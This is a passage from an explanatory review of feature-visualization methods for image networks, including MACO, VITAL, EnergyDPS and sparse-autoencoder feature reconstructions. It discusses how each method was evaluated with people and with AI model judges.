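The most relevant evidence comes from the covering task with 174 people. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images, and 1.9 times as high as with images from the 2017 method. For example, if people were right 60% of the time without images, they would be right 79% of the time with MACO images and 66% of the time with images from the 2017 method. The team also tested versions of the MACO images in which the parts that had mattered little during optimisation were transparent. People did no better with these versions. The odds of a correct answer were 2.0 times as high as with no images, which was not significantly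 different from the 2.5 for the ordinary MACO images.

This is good evidence that a better method can help people predict what a network does, but it covers only class units. Someone who recognises broccoli in the synthetic image can choose the copy in which the broccoli is still visible, and the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. Channels in the middle of a network have no such name, and the MACO experiment didn't test them.

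### Matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method by Görgün and colleagues, searches for an image whose activations are distributed like those of a set of reference images, instead of one that maximises an activation. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the pieces of photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

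For every channel in a few chosen layers, the program sorts the activations at all $n$ positions from lowest to highest and compares them with the sorted activations for the references:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar{z}'_{(i)}\big)^2$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest activation in the synthetic image and $\bar{z}'_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th lowest activations in the references. Suppose a channel has four positions, and a photograph with one dog's snout gives 0, 0, 1 and 8. A synthetic image with snouts everywhere might give 8, 9, 9 and 9. The loss is then $(64 + 81 + 64 + 1)/4 = 52.5$, so the optimisation removes most of the snouts. Activation maximisation would have kept them all.

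Sorting discards positions, so an image with the snout in another corner has a loss of zero. This is useful for a single snout, but it means the loss does little to keep the parts of an animal in the right arrangement. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL, like the other methods they tried, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

If the reference photographs show birds on grass, a synthetic image that matches their activations will also show grass, whether or not the unit responds to grass. For units inside the network, the team therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a unit's activation backwards over the earlier layers.

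The main results for class units don't use this correction, so a VITAL image for "dumbbell" could contain an arm simply because the photographs do, even if arms don't affect the network's output. VITAL therefore loses much of the advantage of methods without a learned prior.

The automated scores for ResNet50 are below. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations. CLIP is a separate model trained on captioned images.

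| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | FID | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |

The FID, a measure of realism, is calculated here from ResNet50's own activations, which VITAL is designed to match, so it partly favours VITAL. CLIP is a fairer test, and it recognised VITAL images almost as often as photographs. DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL, but CLIP recognised less than half as many of its images, so a good FID evidently doesn't guarantee that an image is recognisable.

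The low scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with Fel's results, in which other classifiers recognised most of the MACO images made for a ResNet. The networks and settings differ, but a gap this large suggests that a method's score depends heavily on who runs it.

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to do three things:

- rate from 1 to 5 how well an image fits a given class name;
- rate how well the image for an inner unit fits the pieces of photographs that excite the unit most;
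- describe an image of a class in their own words.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the last, a language model compared each description with the true class name, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods.

None of these tasks involves predicting what the network will do. The one about inner units also favours VITAL, because people rated how closely the images resembled such pieces of photographs, and VITAL builds its images to resemble them. The photographs themselves would have scored highest. VITAL also came first in a separate covering task that did require predictions, but that experiment only compared synthetic images with one another. Neither study tested whether people learn anything from VITAL's images that they couldn't learn from the natural exemplars, which the method needs anyway.

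### Staying close to natural images

The method EnergyDPS, from May 2026, starts from a formal principle. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* treats an explanation as a whole distribution of images instead of a single one. If $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation of a feature, the aim is to find the distribution $q$ that reaches a given average activation $m$ and otherwise differs from $p$ as little as possible:

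$$\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[s(x)] \geq m$$

The quantity on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are the same. Introducing a multiplier $\beta$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(q/p) = \beta s + \text{constant}$, so

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

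where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose natural images come in only three kinds, with activations of 0, 2 and 4:

| | Activation 0 | Activation 2 | Activation 4 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images ($\beta = 0$) | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 1.66 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 3.62 |

As $\beta$ grows, only the most activating images remain, which is the goal of activation maximisation. Smaller values also keep images with moderate activations. A strict cutoff, such as taking the top photographs, discards everything below it. The paper proves that a cutoff with the same average activation is never closer to the natural distribution than the distribution set by $\beta$.

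Nobody can write down $p$, so the researchers use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At step $i$, the program estimates the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ and pushes the current image $x_i$ in the direction that would raise the feature's activation:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}\, s(\hat{x}_0)$$

where $x'_{i-1}$ is the generator's normal next image and $\zeta_i$ a step size. This only approximates $q_\beta$. Exact sampling would require a correction at every noise level that is too difficult to calculate. In the experiments, the program also stops pushing once the activation exceeds a cap, which isn't part of the formula.

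The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a convolutional version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. They tuned all three methods to reach about the same activation as the four photographs that activated each feature most, and the average activations were between 15.3 and 16.5. Matching the activations is an improvement on the early experiments, in which synthetic images excited units ten times as strongly as photographs did.

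EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automated measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On NRQM, another automated measure, EnergyDPS (6.78) and DiffExplainer (6.75) scored almost the same, and MACO scored 4.49. Both measures are based only on how good an image looks, regardless of the feature it is meant to show.

Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 to 4. The four people's average ratings were:

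| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.88 |
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 1.79 |

The paper's summary gives human averages of 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which match only the first three people's scores. Everyone preferred EnergyDPS, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points. The baseline may not be the real MACO, because the appendix describes it as optimising pixels directly, spells out the acronym differently and doesn't mention phases.

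More importantly, these ratings have no right answer, so four clear pictures of a candle get a high score even if the feature responds to something else. The researchers used the top four photographs for every feature to set the activation level, but didn't have anyone rate the photographs.

The generator also influences the result. When the researchers replaced it with one trained only on photographs of faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They accept that the images have to be interpreted relative to the generator, a difficulty that earlier learned priors also had.

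EnergyDPS can aim for a moderate activation, which could matter more than realism. For one feature, images with low activations showed green surfaces with lines, like a tennis court, and the ball became prominent only at high activations. The high-activation images alone would have suggested that the feature detects balls. People did badly in 2023 when they had to predict moderate responses from extreme references, so images with moderate activations might help. This is a single example, and nobody has yet tested such images in a prediction task.

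### Choosing something clearer to visualise

The problem may lie partly in the units being visualised. EnergyDPS was used to generate images for 100 single neurons and 100 features from the sparse autoencoder, and GPT-5.4 rated the images. The average rating was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features, with 28% of neurons and 74% of features scoring above 2.5.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found a similar difference for vision transformers with MACO. For each prediction, they made an image that excites the six units that had contributed most to that prediction. A vision transformer assigned 11% of these images to the expected class when they were made with ordinary units, and 99% when they were made with features from a sparse autoencoder. For ResNet-50, though, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 92%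 to 83%. The choice of what to maximise can therefore matter a great deal in transformers. The test shows that the images contain evidence the classifier uses, but not that people can read it, because no people took part.

### Patches instead of whole photographs

Other researchers have stopped using synthetic images for these features and improved the photographs instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines sparse autoencoder features in every layer of three vision transformers. It cites the earlier experiments as a reason for not using feature visualization.

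Whole photographs made it hard to tell what features in the early layers detect, because these features often respond to one patch. A 224×224-pixel photograph contains 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, so the relevant part may be about half a percent of the picture. The researchers therefore showed the most activating patches next to the most activating photographs. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lies within one patch.

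They used these displays to describe and sort about 6,600 features. They also mixed features with ordinary neurons and rated how understandable each was without knowing which was which. Sixteen people with no expertise in the field rated them the same way. Both groups found the features easier to understand than the neurons in every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features seemed to represent things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

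The ratings compare features with neurons, not patches with whole photographs, so the evidence that patches help is the researchers' own experience. The benefit is very plausible for early layers. Some features, however, respond to a fixed place in the image whatever it contains, so their top patches may have nothing in common and can't explain them. The researchers identified these features by calculating the mutual information between a feature's activation and the position of the patch, which measures how strongly one depends on the other. They then displayed each feature as a map of its average activation at every position.

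### Turning a feature up and down

Photographs still don't show which of two properties a feature represents when the two always occur together. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (November 2026) give an example of two features that respond to almost the same places in the same photographs, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. They distinguish such features by changing a feature inside the network and turning the result back into a picture.

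A vision transformer describes each patch $p$ with a list of numbers $h_p$. If $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ there and $w_k$ the feature's direction in the autoencoder, the edited list is

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. The program edits only the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four patches. It then runs the rest of the network, and a decoder trained to reconstruct images from such lists produces the picture.

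The viewer can then compare two versions of the same photograph that should differ only in the feature. In one case, the photographs that activated the feature most strongly showed birds with pale tails, so it could have been responding to the colour, the pose or flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter.

To find out whether the reconstructions help, Gu and colleagues used forward simulation with a model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of people. It saw an explanation and two new photographs, and had to choose the one that activates the feature more. The two photographs were similar overall, but one activated the feature at most 15% as strongly as the other. The team tested 1,000 features with five pairs each for every combination of dataset and vision model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 50% for guessing:

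| Dataset and vision model | Top photographs | Top + reconstructions | Top + bottom photographs | Top + bottom + reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
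| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding "bottom" photographs, those that activate the feature least, to the top photographs raised the score by five points on average. Adding the reconstructions as well raised it by one more point, with gains in seven of the eight cases. For ImageNet with DINOv3, the reconstructions lowered the score, by 3.3 points when there were no bottom photographs. The reconstructions seem to help most where categories differ in small details, but the bottom photographs helped far more.

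The reconstructions are also not fully reliable. When the team ran the edited pictures through the network again, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, so a picture meant to show more of a feature sometimes shows less of it. The figure was 87.0% for features that describe the whole image, which the team changed indirectly by editing many patch features at once.

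### A model in place of people

A model can be tested on far more questions than any group of volunteers. The table is based on 40,000 pairs of photographs, each judged with several kinds of explanation. If the same model does better with one set of pictures than with another, that set probably contains more usable information, or at least has it in a form the model can use. Researchers can therefore use a model to compare many versions of a method and decide which to test with people.

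A test that uses a model in place of people can't show that people would notice the same information. The model may detect a slight colour change that people overlook, or fail to detect something they see at once. Gu and colleagues had no people do the task, so nobody knows whether a one-point gain for the model means any gain for people. There was better evidence for the automated score of 2024, because Zimmermann's team had checked it against people's answers, including answers about new units.

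In the EnergyDPS ratings, both AI models and all four people put EnergyDPS first. Gemini rated MACO well above DiffExplainer, while GPT-5.4 rated DiffExplainer slightly higher. Three of the four people preferred MACO to DiffExplainer. Model judges may therefore be good enough to detect large differences, but the effect of the reconstructions is small.

The model may also choose correctly without having worked out what the feature is. In a smaller test with 200 features, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra first describe the feature in one sentence, then choose between the photographs using only that sentence. When it based the description on top and bottom photographs, it was right in 67.3% of cases, and adding the reconstructions made no difference (67.1%). When it could look at the pictures directly, adding the reconstructions raised its score from 69.4% to 72.9%. The team attributes this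 to a sentence being unable to hold everything the pictures show. The model may also have been matching appearances without identifying the feature, much as people can in the original task.
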